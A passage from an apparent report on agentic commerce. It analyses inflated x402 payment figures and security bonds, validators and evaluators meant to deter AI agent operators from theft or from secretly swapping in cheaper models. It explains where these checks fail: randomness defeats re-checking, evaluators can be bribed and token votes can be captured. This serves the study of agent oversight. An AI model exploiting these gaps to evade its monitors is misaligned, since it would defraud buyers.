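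Ling, Zhou and colleagues tested that reading in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (July 2026). They collected the 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

The usual signs of fake trading are little use here because honest agents also run around the clock, pay the same tiny amount thousands of times and draw their money from one company's account. The researchers therefore checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where the recipients sent it next. They then linked wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or an improbable pattern in their addresses, and sorted the payments as follows.

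| Category | What the records establish | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | One wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | No link connects payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% |

The researchers call only the fictitious payments manufactured. The internal payments, which are also part of the 85%, may reflect real business. For example, a platform that holds its customers' wallets might use x402 to keep its own books. But internal payments are not evidence that independent buyers chose a seller. Some of the links are also less certain than others. Excluding groups that rest on only one kind of evidence lowers the combined share of fictitious and internal payments from 85% of the total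 to 72%.

The timing of the payments is a separate check. Wallets that paid services in a public catalogue, and that belonged to no linked group, mostly followed a daily rhythm, as would be expected if people were setting the agents' tasks. Wallets in the fictitious and internal categories mostly paid at a steady rate day and night. The number of payers also fell, from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, whereas a growing market should gain payers. Over the same period, the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 920.

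Ling, Zhou and colleagues could only place the value of genuine trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all trade they could not prove fictitious, while the lower is the unattributed money that reached sellers in Coinbase's catalogue. The lower figure is also uncertain because two wallets can share an owner without leaving a trace, and the catalogue omits private sellers who may have real customers.

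A few groups of wallets produced much of the traffic. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another group sent 31.6 million payments, totaling $415,765, to a single recipient. The recipient returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group, so the net cost was $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment. If the group had lost one cent on each payment, it would have spent more than $315,000.

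Facilitators paid the network's fees for the payers. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each settlement, and the number of payments had its largest lasting fall of the period. The fall fits the rule that a charge stops activity worth less than the charge. But some large groups of wallets were shutting down at about the same time, and the researchers could not separate the two possible causes.

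Hodge, at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half of the value. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The estimate assumes that agents pay varying prices, so it may miss an agent that buys from only one service.

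A Visa-commissioned study removed only the wash trading (trading with oneself to inflate volume) and tests it could identify. This milder adjustment left 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million up to April 2026. An Artemis analyst quoted in a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* removed wash trades from one 30-day total, which reduced it from $3 million on the blockchain to $1.6 million, while the figure being cited was $24 million. These analysts agree that the headline figures overstate demand, but they disagree widely about how much.

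### Payment counts as evidence of trust

Sellers have a reason to inflate their payment counts, because public indexes rank services by completed payments and promoters of some related tokens cite payment volume. An agent that picks sellers from such a ranking may reward the seller that made the most payments to itself.

Even a genuine payment is weak evidence of quality. An x402 buyer commits to paying before seeing the answer, so the number of payments includes unhappy customers as well as happy ones. Repeat purchases by independent buyers would be better evidence, because those buyers have seen earlier answers, but a payment total does not distinguish these purchases from those made by one operator with several wallets. Reviews that carry a proof of payment have the same problem, since a seller can pay itself and then write the review.

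Most sellers have also earned so little that the risk of losing future payments gives them little reason to pass up a $700 theft. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these shared only 811 recipient accounts. Of those accounts, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median lifetime revenue among the 624 was $3.96.

A long record of payments can also cost very little to fake. The group with 31.6 million payments spent 0.02 cents on each one. At that rate, an operator could build a record of 10,000 sales for about $2.20. If that record won the operator the supplies job, the $2.20 would hardly reduce the gain from theft.

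## Security bonds, their size and their cost

A bond is harder to fake than a sales record, because the operator has to hand over real money before the job begins.

### The life of a bond

CSIRO's *Security Deposit*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, describes a basic version in which a smart contract holds the bond and pays it to the other parties as compensation if the user is dishonest. For the agent that buys $1,000 of supplies, a bond would go through four stages:

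1. The operator deposits $800 with a smart contract or a bank, and the agent gets access to the buyer's money.
2. The agent does the job. The operator cannot withdraw the deposit in the meantime.
3. The buyer has a fixed period, say seven days, to check the boxes and receipts and to present evidence of misconduct.
4. If no complaint succeeds, the operator gets the $800 back. Otherwise the operator forfeits all or part of it.

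Arbitrum One, a network that settles its transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, uses bonds in this way. Participants called validators post claims about the network's current state, and anyone can dispute a claim within seven days, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes*. Validators can withdraw their bonds once the network has confirmed their latest claim. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* says that if posting were free, anyone could post conflicting claims and delay other people's withdrawals from seven days to 14. Seven days may be enough when software can check the claim, but a buyer of supplies might not notice a missing printer until someone needs it.

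In some designs, operators lose only part of the bond for lesser offences. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Incentive Patterns*, a catalogue of designs for controlling agents, suggests deducting 10% for a minor error such as a wrong format, 30% for exceeding usage limits, 50% for unauthorised access to data and 100% for deception. An agent can appeal, which stops further deductions until an arbitrator decides. A sliding scale spares honest operators from losing the whole bond over a small mistake, but it lowers the penalty for any theft that the arbitrator puts in a lower category. If diverting money counted as a 50% offence, the $800 bond would put only $400 at risk.

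### How large a bond has to be

The minimum follows from the deterrence condition. Let G be the net gain from cheating, p the probability of proof and s the share of the bond that the operator then forfeits. For a one-off job, the bond B has to satisfy

p × s × B > G, or B > G / (p × s).

In the running example, if the operator forfeits the whole bond, it has to exceed $640 / 0.8 = $800.

A $700 bond, like an order to repay, would cover the buyer's loss but would not deter the operator. If the buyer could also recover the stolen $700 whenever the theft was proved, any bond above $100 would deter the operator. A $100 spending limit also helps, because it lowers the net gain to $40 and the minimum bond to $50.

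Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, express the bond as a share of the money that customers entrust to an agent. Let θ be the share the agent can steal, f its fee as a share of the same money, and a the cost of tying up each dollar of the bond. Let K be the cost of returning to business after a theft, and V the most money that customers ever entrust to the agent. Looking only at the current job, the bond has to exceed the share

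(θ − f − K/V) / (1 − a).

Their simulations use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, the same values as the running example. If returning to business costs nothing and a is close to zero, the bond must exceed 64% of the money, or $640 on a $1,000 job. This is less than $800 because the model treats forfeiture as certain. Future income can lower the required bond further, since an operator who expects more work has more to lose.

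All these formulas depend on p, which nobody knows exactly. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, therefore recommends a threefold safety margin:

B = 3V / (p × s),

where V is the value of the whole job. For the supplies job this gives $3,750, nearly five times the minimum. For a $100,000 job, *AgentCity* arrives at a bond of about $376,000.

A bond also has to grow with the number of jobs it covers. Suppose the operator takes on ten such jobs at once with a single $800 bond and gains $6,400 by stealing from all ten buyers. If the thefts come to light together or not at all, the expected loss is only $640, and even if they were certain to be proven, the operator would lose no more than $800. With a separate bond for each job, the operator would have to post $8,000.

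A shared bond could be somewhat smaller if the operator forfeited all of it for a single proven theft. If each buyer's chance of proving a theft is independent of the others', an operator who steals from all ten is almost certain to be caught at least once, so slightly more than $6,400 is enough. But one wrongful finding would cost an honest operator the whole $6,400. Lido, a service that pools deposits for running Ethereum, has a similar shared bond. According to Lido's *Penalties*, each operator's bond covers all of that operator's validators. For some violations, Lido deducts the assessed loss plus a fine.

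Several jobs can safely share a bond only if whoever holds it knows about all of them. If $8,000 is enough to cover ten jobs, an operator who pledges the same $8,000 for ten jobs on each of two marketplaces has enough for only half of them.

### What it costs to tie up the money

An honest operator gets the bond back but cannot use the money in the meantime. If the operator could earn or would have to pay interest at a yearly rate r, a bond B held for t days costs

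B × r × t / 365.

At 10% a year, an $800 bond costs about $1.53 for seven days (2.6% of the $60 fee) and $6.58 for 30 days (11%). The cost rises quickly when misconduct is hard to prove, because the bond has to be larger.

| Rate of proof | Minimum bond | Cost for 7 days | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $674 | $1.29 | $5.54 |
| 80% | $800 | $1.53 | $6.58 |
| 50% | $1,280 | $2.45 | $10.52 |
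| 20% | $3,200 | $6.14 | $26.30 |
| 1% | $64,000 | $122.74 | $526.03 |

Becker's policy of catching few offenders and fining them enormously therefore stops working when operators must deposit the fine in advance, because honest operators, who would never owe the fine, still lose interest on the bond for every job. For a seven-day bond, the interest exceeds the $60 fee when fewer than about 2% of offences are proven; for a 30-day bond, the threshold is about 9%.

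A longer complaint period gives the buyer more time to find evidence, but it may not be worth the interest. If buyers can prove a theft half the time within seven days and 80% of the time within 30, the longer period lowers the bond from $1,280 to $800 but raises the interest on it from $2.45 to $6.58. An operator with enough money for the larger bond would rather post it for seven days.

For an operator with little money, the interest rate understates the cost of a bond. An operator with exactly $800 can do only one job at a time. If each job ties up the bond for seven days, that operator can do 52 jobs a year and earn $3,120 in fees, compared with 12 jobs and $720 if each job ties it up for 30 days.

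If this cost exceeds the fee, honest work loses money, and a bigger bond could make cheating more attractive. Gatta and colleagues call this possibility "over-staking" and leave it for future work. The supplies job is far from that point, since the interest on an $800 bond would take about nine months to use up the fee, compared with three and a half days for a $64,000 bond.

Their model also predicts that larger bonds make honest operators put less effort into their work. The interest reduces the profit on each future job, so the operator has less reason to spend money on good service to win those jobs. They derive this for operators who never cheat and conclude that a marketplace should require the smallest bond that prevents cheating. *AgentCity* instead adds a threefold margin. Which is better depends on how badly a marketplace might misjudge the rate of proof. Neither work tests its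 rule on real operators.

Gatta and colleagues mention that whoever holds the bond could invest the money and pay the operator the return. They also suggest taking deposits in tokens that are hard to sell, because an operator gives up less by locking them away. But such tokens could defeat the bond's purpose, because an operator with little use for them may not mind losing them much.

### Operators who cannot raise the money

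The case for bonds is older than blockchains. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied how to stop officials from taking bribes. *Becker Stigler (1974)*, a set of research notes from 2016, presents a version of their model in which a government sets an official's wages over two periods. An official who takes a bribe worth b is caught with probability p and loses the job, so the official will refuse the bribe if the second-period wage exceeds what other work would pay by more than b / p. The government can recover the cost of these high wages by charging an entrance fee, which is in effect a bond that the official earns back through the wages. With b at $640 and p at 80%, the fee would be $800.

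Many people, however, cannot pay such a fee. In the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) notes that bonds are impractical for poor workers and shows what this costs the employer. In one example, an executive could get a payoff of 5 elsewhere and needs another 10 to make up for working hard. If the contract can make the executive pay for bad results, the company can secure hard work for an average wage of 15. If the executive has no money to lose, the company has to offer 25 for good results and nothing for bad ones, an average of 22.5.

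Higher pay is a poor substitute for a bond in the supplies job. An operator with only $300 to deposit expects to lose $240 by stealing, so honest work would have to pay more than $460 to be the better choice. A buyer is unlikely to pay that much for help in spending $1,000, so the job will go to someone with more money, who may be no more honest. *AgentCity* acknowledges the same problem on a larger scale. At 10% a year, its $376,000 bond costs only about $720 a week, but few operators have $376,000. The paper concludes that only those with cheap capital, such as institutions and investment pools, could sensibly take part in the riskiest jobs.

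A third party called a surety, usually a company, can help by promising to pay the bond if the operator misbehaves, in return for a fee. Builders have long used sureties, and San Francisco required contractors on its BART subway to have a bond for 100% of the job. Rasmusen reports that surety companies generally backed contractors for five to 20 times their net worth and charged 0.6% of the bond per year. On those terms, an operator with a net worth of $300 could get $1,500 to $6,000 of backing, and an $800 bond would cost about nine cents a week.

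An unknown operator of an AI agent would probably have to pay much more, because a surety does not by itself make theft unprofitable. A surety that pays a claim normally tries to recover the money from the operator, but an operator with only $300 has little to lose. The buyer is protected, but the surety now bears the risk of theft. It can limit that risk by refusing operators it does not trust or by requiring its approval for large payments. It is better placed to do this than a buyer who hires the operator once, because it can follow the same operator over many jobs.

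### Bonds for AI agents

Olas, a protocol for running AI services, already requires deposits for agents. Several operators run copies of the same agent, and each operator locks a deposit for every copy it runs. The copies monitor one another. If one departs from the agreed code, another can send evidence to the blockchain, and the offending operator loses the deposit. This works only if enough copies follow the agreed code, typically at least two-thirds.

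The owner who sets up the agent also makes a deposit, equal to the largest one required for an instance. This gives the owner a reason to release the operators' money at the end. Olas' *Manage the life cycle of a service* explains that the operators need this protection because the owner has to terminate the agent and then unbond the instances. The stages it lists include no fixed period for complaints.

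Olas does not let an operator register the same instance with two agents at once, which prevents one deposit from covering both. But the deposit is for each instance, not each job, so one that is large enough when an instance handles $1,000 in the morning may be too small when it handles $10,000 in the afternoon. Forfeiture also requires evidence that an instance departed from its code. If the code itself overpays a supplier owned by a friend, instances that run it as written do not trigger a forfeiture.

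Immunefi, which runs a bug bounty programme for Olas's software, lists Olas's contracts as deployed on Ethereum and seven other blockchains, so the deposits are technically feasible. Judging whether they deter cheating would require figures on the size of the deposits, the money each instance controls and how often operators cheat.

AgentBound Tokens, non-transferable records of an agent's conduct that would serve as collateral, are much further from use. Chaffer (2025) proposes them in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* and calls the proposal preliminary and "purely theoretical". An agent would lose tokens for an offence, and would also be temporarily excluded if it repeated the offence. Chaffer also raises the possibility of losses that grow exponentially for large holders.

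Nobody can sell such a token, so it has no market price and taking it cannot compensate a victim. The operator loses only the work that the token makes possible until it earns or buys a replacement. Suppose the operator earns $60 a week with the token and needs four weeks and a $50 audit to get a new one. Losing the token costs $290. If theft is proven 80% of the time, the expected penalty is $232, well below the $640 gain from theft. To deter theft as well as an $800 bond, losing the token would have to keep the operator out of business for 12.5 weeks, on top of the $50 audit.

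The tokens have one advantage over cash, because an honest operator with little money can earn them. This makes them more like a reputation than a bond. Chaffer also imagines an agent leasing its safety certificate to a delivery fleet while remaining liable for the fleet's actions. The rent would make the token worth more to its holder, but leasing would also let a fleet benefit from a safety record it had not earned.

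*AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) proposes that agents deposit either AgentBound Tokens or governance tokens, which carry voting rights in the system. If the governance tokens can be sold, losing them costs the operator their market price. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds made of computing time or credits for using AI models, which operators would otherwise have to buy, but leaves the details to future work.

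| Design | What the operator puts up | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | Tokens with a market price | Running, for claims that software can check |
| Lido | One bond for all of an operator's validators | Running, for validators |
| Olas | A deposit for each agent instance | Running, for AI agents |
| *AgentCity* | Money, about 3.8 times the value of a high-risk job | Proposal |
| Chaffer | Certificates that cannot be sold | Theoretical proposal |
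| *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* | AgentBound Tokens or governance tokens | Proposal |
| *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* | Computing time, reputation or payments in escrow | Proposal, without a detailed design |

### Ethereum's record

Ethereum's validators post bonds to take part in approving new blocks of transactions. They lose part of the bond, a penalty called slashing, if they sign two conflicting blocks or votes. The two signatures prove the offence, so detection is quick and needs little judgement. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. Other participants identified about 81% of the offences within ten slots, or two minutes.

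By February 2024 the number of slashed validators had risen to 414, out of about 1,174,000 that had ever made a deposit. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributes all 414 cases to operational errors "as far as we know". Consensys sells validator services and may prefer that explanation, but later cases are consistent with it. In September 2025, 39 validators were slashed at about the same time. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that routine maintenance at Ankr, a staking company, triggered one group of slashings. Investigators believed the other group occurred because a second set-up was signing for the same validators.

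By June 2026, Rated's *Slashings*, a public tracker, had counted 573 slashed Ethereum validators in 151 incidents. As far as anyone can tell, most of the people penalized were careless, and in such cases a penalty works only by making operators take more care. Attacks on Ethereum could be rare because the bonds deter them or because few validators had anything to gain, and the records don't show which.

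Some of them seem to have done so. Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243 of the 573 slashings, but for only one in the last two years of the count. Solo operators account for 227, including 62 in those two years. The large operators may have learned from their losses, or better software may have prevented the same mistakes. Neither would do much to help the buyer of supplies prove a theft, because a thief who diverts $700 does not leave two conflicting signatures.

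### Bonds for cleaning up mines

Coal mining in the United States is a harder test of security bonds, because the harm appears slowly and is expensive to repair. Before mining begins, an operator must post a bond that covers the full cost of restoring the land, as Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Overview of Federal Coal Program* (2025) explains. The operator gets the bond back after restoring the land. Otherwise the regulator uses it for the clean-up. To prove the land is restored, operators must show successful replanting for five years, or ten in dry areas, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

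Operators forfeited more than 450 of these bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. According to Courthouse News, states told GAO that the money covered the clean-up in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%, and that they did not yet know the result in the other 26%. About three in ten of the bonds with a known result were therefore too small.

One reason, EHS Daily Advisor reports, is that some operators did not mine as planned, so the original estimate no longer applied. Unexpected costs also arise later, such as treating polluted water for many years, and regulators told GAO that it can be difficult to get operators to add money at that point. The bond in the running example could likewise become too small if the buyer raised the agent's spending limit halfway through the job. A marketplace would have to demand the extra deposit before the limit goes up, while the operator still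 has a reason to pay it.

A bond's value depends on what backs it as well as on its size. Of the $10.2 billion in coal bonds that regulators held in 2017, about 76% came from sureties and 12% were backed by collateral. The other 12% were self-bonds, which rest on the mining company's own finances. If the company cannot pay for the clean-up, it cannot honour a self-bond either. Three of the largest US coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, and GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

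Outside guarantors can fail too. In a public comment to the state of Idaho, Walkins (2019) quotes an earlier GAO finding that some guarantors of other kinds of mine went bankrupt and could not pay all the costs they had guaranteed. A surety for AI agents would face a similar danger if one faulty model caused losses for many of its customers in the same week.

Bonds need regular checks to make sure they are still large enough. In November 2007, operators of 1,463 mines for gold, silver and other hard minerals on federal land had posted about $982 million. The agency in charge calculated a total shortfall of $28 million at 52 of the mines, but GAO's *Hardrock Mining* put the shortfall at $61 million. GAO also found that in 2018 the US Forest Service could not tell whether the $251 million it held was enough, because the necessary information was in more than 500 paper files in 14 states. A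 marketplace for agents could avoid relying on paper files by having software compare each agent's bond with the money the agent controls before every new job. The marketplace would still have to estimate harm beyond losses from the buyer's account, such as the damage when an agent breaks into another company's systems.

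## Who decides that a bond is forfeited, and who receives it

An $800 bond deters theft in the supplies job only if someone can establish that a theft took place. Whoever does this, whether a person or a program, is the evaluator. An evaluator who misses thefts lowers the rate of proof. An evaluator who sees thefts that never happened takes money from honest operators, which makes honest work less attractive. If an honest operator also loses the bond with probability w, the condition for a bond forfeited in full, p × B > G, becomes

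(p − w) × B > G.

If an evaluator punishes 80% of dishonest operators (p) and 1% of honest ones (w), the bond has to exceed $640 / (0.80 − 0.01), or about $810. If the evaluator punishes both groups equally often, no bond is large enough.

Wrongful forfeitures hardly change the size of the bond, but they are expensive for honest operators. A 1% chance of wrongly losing $800 costs $8 a job on average, more than the interest on the bond even over 30 days. At 7.5%, the average loss would equal the whole $60 fee.

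### Re-running the work

If the job is a computation with one right answer, the evaluator can be a program. The developers of AgentChain, a system for buying computing work, described their method in the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a draft Ethereum standard for registering agents and recording their conduct:

1. The buyer puts the payment in escrow. The worker locks up collateral and returns a result, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the computation.
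2. For at least 24 hours, anyone can dispute the result.
3. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly split the computation into smaller parts until they find the single step on which they disagree. For four billion steps, this takes 11 rounds.
4. A program checks that one step. The loser forfeits its bond, and the winner collects both bonds and the payment.

The blockchain checks only one step, so it can cheaply settle a dispute about even a huge computation. But somebody has to repeat the whole computation to notice a wrong result, and doing so earns little if cheating is rare.

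Validators can save money by repeating only a random sample of the work. Noda's *Warden's Bet on Becoming the EigenLayer of AI Agents* describes SPEX, a protocol that does this for AI models. Suppose an agent saves eight cents per answer by secretly using a cheaper model than it promised. If validators re-run 5% of its answers and always detect the switch, a penalty above $0.08 / 0.05, or $1.60, for each detected answer makes the switch unprofitable.

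A switch to a cheaper model is hard to detect. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different but equally good answers to the same question. Noda, who writes for a company that sells blockchain services, acknowledges that slashing "loses teeth" if validators cannot tell a lie from a different but valid answer. Validators could accept any answer that is similar enough, but a cheaper model's answers will often pass that test too. Under a stricter test, honest operators would sometimes lose their bonds. If they wrongly lost an $800 bond on 5% of jobs, they would lose an average of $40 a job.

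Operators can switch off the deliberate randomness, or use secure hardware that certifies which model ran. Either would help show that the operator used the promised model, but that model can still give a bad answer. For the supplies job, re-running the agent would not show whether the printer arrived or whether it was a sensible choice.

Proof software can also have bugs. A bug report from an Immunefi audit contest describes how an honest participant's bond could be locked forever by someone else's mistaken challenge. Lido deducts penalties immediately only when a program can prove the offence. Where a false alarm is possible, it first locks the money and allows time for a challenge. In these cases it also separates the power to report an offence from the power to apply the penalty.

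### An evaluator named in the contract

When software cannot check the work, the parties can agree beforehand on someone who will. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft Ethereum standard, set out an escrow that works this way:

1. The buyer creates a job, names one evaluator and sets an expiry date.
2. The buyer and seller agree on a price, and the buyer pays it into escrow. The buyer can no longer withdraw it alone.
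3. The seller does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a fingerprint of a file.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, which releases the payment to the seller, or rejects it, which refunds the buyer.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry date, anyone can trigger the refund.

The evaluator can be a person, an AI agent, a smart contract or the buyer, so a human expert can judge an essay and a program can check a calculation. But the evaluator's decision can't be appealed. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator "can complete or reject arbitrarily", and for valuable jobs they recommend evaluators with a reputation or a stake.

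A buyer who is also the evaluator can take good work and keep the $60 by rejecting it or waiting for the job to expire. An evaluator who secretly works for the seller can approve work that nobody did. Even an independent evaluator may be biased towards approval, because the sample code published with the standard pays evaluators a share of the price when they accept work and nothing when they reject it. At a 5% share, the evaluator of the supplies job would earn $3 by approving it.

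A contract can check that the seller and the evaluator have different addresses, but not that different people control them. One developer in the discussion of *ERC-8183* therefore suggests drawing evaluators at random from a pool of people who have put down deposits. If the chance of selection depends on the size of the deposit, a thief gains nothing by splitting the same money among many accounts. A thief with 10% of the pool's deposits would still get an accomplice as evaluator on one job in ten. In the running example, this would lower the share of thefts that are proved from 80% to 72% and raise the minimum bond from $800 to $889.

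Subjective work is hard to evaluate even when the evaluator is honest. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, one developer who had run a similar marketplace since December 2025 reported that it took a lot of trial and error to get a reliable evaluator for research and creative work. ThoughtProof, which builds evaluators from several AI models, reported there that its three models agreed on 49 of 50 clear test cases but disagreed on 10 of 50 borderline ones. ThoughtProof wrote the questions itself, and two of the models were almost equally strict, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests.

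In another trial, two of ThoughtProof's three models approved a piece of work, but it was rejected because the third did not. A rule like this catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. If each of three models independently rejects 2% of good work by mistake, 5.9% of good work will be rejected. With an $800 bond at stake, that would cost an honest operator about $47 a job on average.

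The verdict is also all or nothing, so if one box out of 20 is missing, the evaluator must release the whole fee or none of it. In August 2026, developers in the *ERC-8183* discussion agreed to keep this rule and to leave it to whoever calls the contract to combine several opinions.

A more basic problem for the supplies job is that the escrow holds only the $60 fee, which a thief has already decided to give up, and the core standard requires no bond from the seller. Developers can attach extra programs called hooks, and Crapis and colleagues give an example for jobs where the seller handles the buyer's money. Their hook forwards the money to the seller, who must deposit the resulting assets before submitting the work. If the seller never submits anything, the recovery steps they list return the fee to the buyer but not the money. A seller could therefore keep the full $1,000 unless another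 hook required a bond.

### Validators who vote with their own deposits

A group of validators is harder to bribe than one evaluator if its members act independently. *ERC-8033* (Parikh and Ross, 2025) proposes councils of AI agents that each deposit a bond and then answer a question. Each agent commits to a sealed answer and reveals it later, so that it cannot copy the others. Such a council could consider receipts and delivery photographs as well as computations.

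Many voting systems treat the majority's answer as correct and penalise voters who disagree with it, so voters who cannot talk to one another do best by giving the answer they expect others to give. That answer is usually correct if the facts are obvious. When it is unclear whether an agent chose a good printer, voters may guess the popular answer instead of examining the evidence.

They also need to be paid for examining it. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used records from the betting site Polymarket to estimate the rewards needed. In 99% of the disputes that their system would accept, the total reward was at most about $20 if evidence was cheap to check, about $120 under their middle cost assumption, and less than $500 if checks were expensive. A $120 reward is twice the fee for the supplies job, but if 2% of jobs led to a dispute, it would add only $2.40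 to the cost of the average job.

Deposits deter corrupt voting only if the voters who would have to collude would together lose more than they could gain. If nine validators decide the supplies job by majority, a thief needs five of them, and each must have more than $640 / 5, or $128, at risk. If their chance of being caught is only 80%, each must have more than $160 at risk.

When the majority's answer is treated as correct by definition, a corrupt majority keeps its deposits, while honest voters may lose theirs. Liu and colleagues would let anyone who believes a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a second, more trusted reviewer. This reviewer could take the deposits of those who voted wrongly and use them to compensate the people those voters harmed. The design is safer if such a reviewer exists, and the reviewer doesn't have to hear every routine case.

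### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

Some systems send disputes to a jury. AgentBond, which its developers were running on a test network, shows three reviewers the buyer's request, the agent's program and the delivered work, and two matching votes decide the dispute. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of disputes.

A much larger jury decides disputes at UMA, an oracle (a service that reports facts about the outside world to a blockchain). Polymarket uses UMA to establish which bets have won. Originally, anyone could propose an outcome by posting a bond, and the proposal stood if nobody objected. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. When they do, holders of UMA's token vote for 48 to 96 hours, and those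 who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Its trading volume was about $7 million. No agreement had been reached when someone posted the $750 bond required to propose an outcome and proposed "yes". Others disputed the proposal, but UMA's voters upheld it. Malwa (2025) reports in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the probability of a deal implied by the market price jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March.

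Suspicion fell on a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and had voted "yes". *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) puts the cost of acquiring that many tokens at more than $2 million and calls the vote an attack. UMA's supporters replied that the oracle had worked as intended. The wallet was among the five largest stakers, but without a vote count it is impossible to tell whether its vote decided the outcome.

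Profit does not explain the vote very well. The biggest winner on the contract made about $55,000. Even if that person also owned the wallet, a 3% fall in the value of the tokens would have wiped out the gain. UMA relies on this kind of deterrence. During a later dispute, its chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the token would become worthless if the system were manipulated. But the prospect of such a loss cannot deter voters who are mistaken or who don't expect the price to fall. A fall in the price also makes the system easier to attack again, because buying enough votes costs less.

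*SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. It cites the Ukraine contract as a case where smaller voters may have been afraid to contradict a large holder. Sealed votes reduce that pressure, but a large holder can still announce its position in advance. Using larger panels for appeals would make the final decision more expensive to buy.

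Polymarket said the outcome contradicted its own clarification of the rules but refused refunds because this was not a "market failure". The people who had correctly bet on "no" therefore lost their money, and the largest loss was about $73,000. Liu and colleagues point out that a fall in the token's price would not have compensated them either.

The main reform that followed restricted who could propose outcomes and left disputes to UMA's voters. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new contract that Polymarket would manage, and in September 2025 Polymarket began limiting proposals to approved addresses. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) claims that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison.

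Those gains are plausible because Liu and colleagues found that more than half of earlier disputes concerned proposals made too soon. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) also found that over 99.7% of first proposals from September to November 2025 matched the final result, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a proposal that nobody disputes automatically becomes the final result. The reform would not have prevented token holders from upholding a wrong answer.

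Thousands of people could check whether Ukraine had signed a deal. In the supplies job, perhaps only the buyer and the operator know what was in the boxes, so a jury would have much less evidence.

### Burning the money or paying the victim

Once an evaluator has found against the operator, the contract can destroy, or "burn", the bond, usually by sending the tokens to an address that nobody can use. The operator loses $800 whether the contract burns the bond or gives it to the buyer, so the choice may seem not to affect deterrence.

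Who receives a forfeited bond matters because buyers supply much of the evidence. Suppose it takes a buyer $20 worth of time to collect receipts and photographs. If the contract burns the bond, the buyer gets nothing for that effort and doesn't recover the $700. If half of all victims didn't complain, the rate of proof would fall from 80% to 40%, and the minimum bond would rise from $800 to $1,600.

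Paying the buyer gives victims a reason to complain, but it gives the same reason to buyers who have lost nothing. One remedy is to make claimants put down a deposit that they lose if the claim fails. If a false claim succeeds with probability s and pays R, it is unprofitable when the deposit D satisfies

D > s × R / (1 − s).

If a claim on the $800 bond has a 5% chance of success, the deposit is $40 / 0.95, or about $42. The deposit rises steeply as the evaluator gets worse.

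| Chance that a false claim succeeds | Minimum deposit for an $800 claim |
|---|---|
| 1% | $8 |
| 5% | $42 |
| 20% | $200 |
| 50% | $800 |

A real victim who can prove the theft 80% of the time loses a $42 deposit in one case out of five, or $8.40 on average, which is worth risking to recover $700. But a buyer who has just lost $700 may not have another $800 to deposit. Without any deposit, false claims would soon cost honest operators a lot. If one buyer in five made a false claim and 5% of these claims succeeded, honest operators would lose their bonds on 1% of jobs, which would cost them the $8 a job calculated earlier.

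An operator who contests a penalty may also have to post a deposit. Tangle, a platform for services backed by stakes, requires a dispute bond. This discourages guilty operators from appealing just to delay the penalty, but it also means that innocent operators need more money to defend themselves.

Compensating victims from a bond allows another kind of fraud when the bond covers several jobs. An operator can pose as one of its own customers, file a claim against itself and collect the bond before the real victims do. A separate bond for each job prevents this, because only the buyer of that job can claim it. Burning the forfeited bond also prevents this, and leaves a dishonest buyer with no payout to share with a corrupt evaluator.

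Designs for agents differ on who should receive a forfeited bond. AgentBond pays the client, and AgentChain pays whoever wins the dispute. For some offences, Lido locks the money and burns it once the report is confirmed, unless the operator chooses to compensate for the loss instead.

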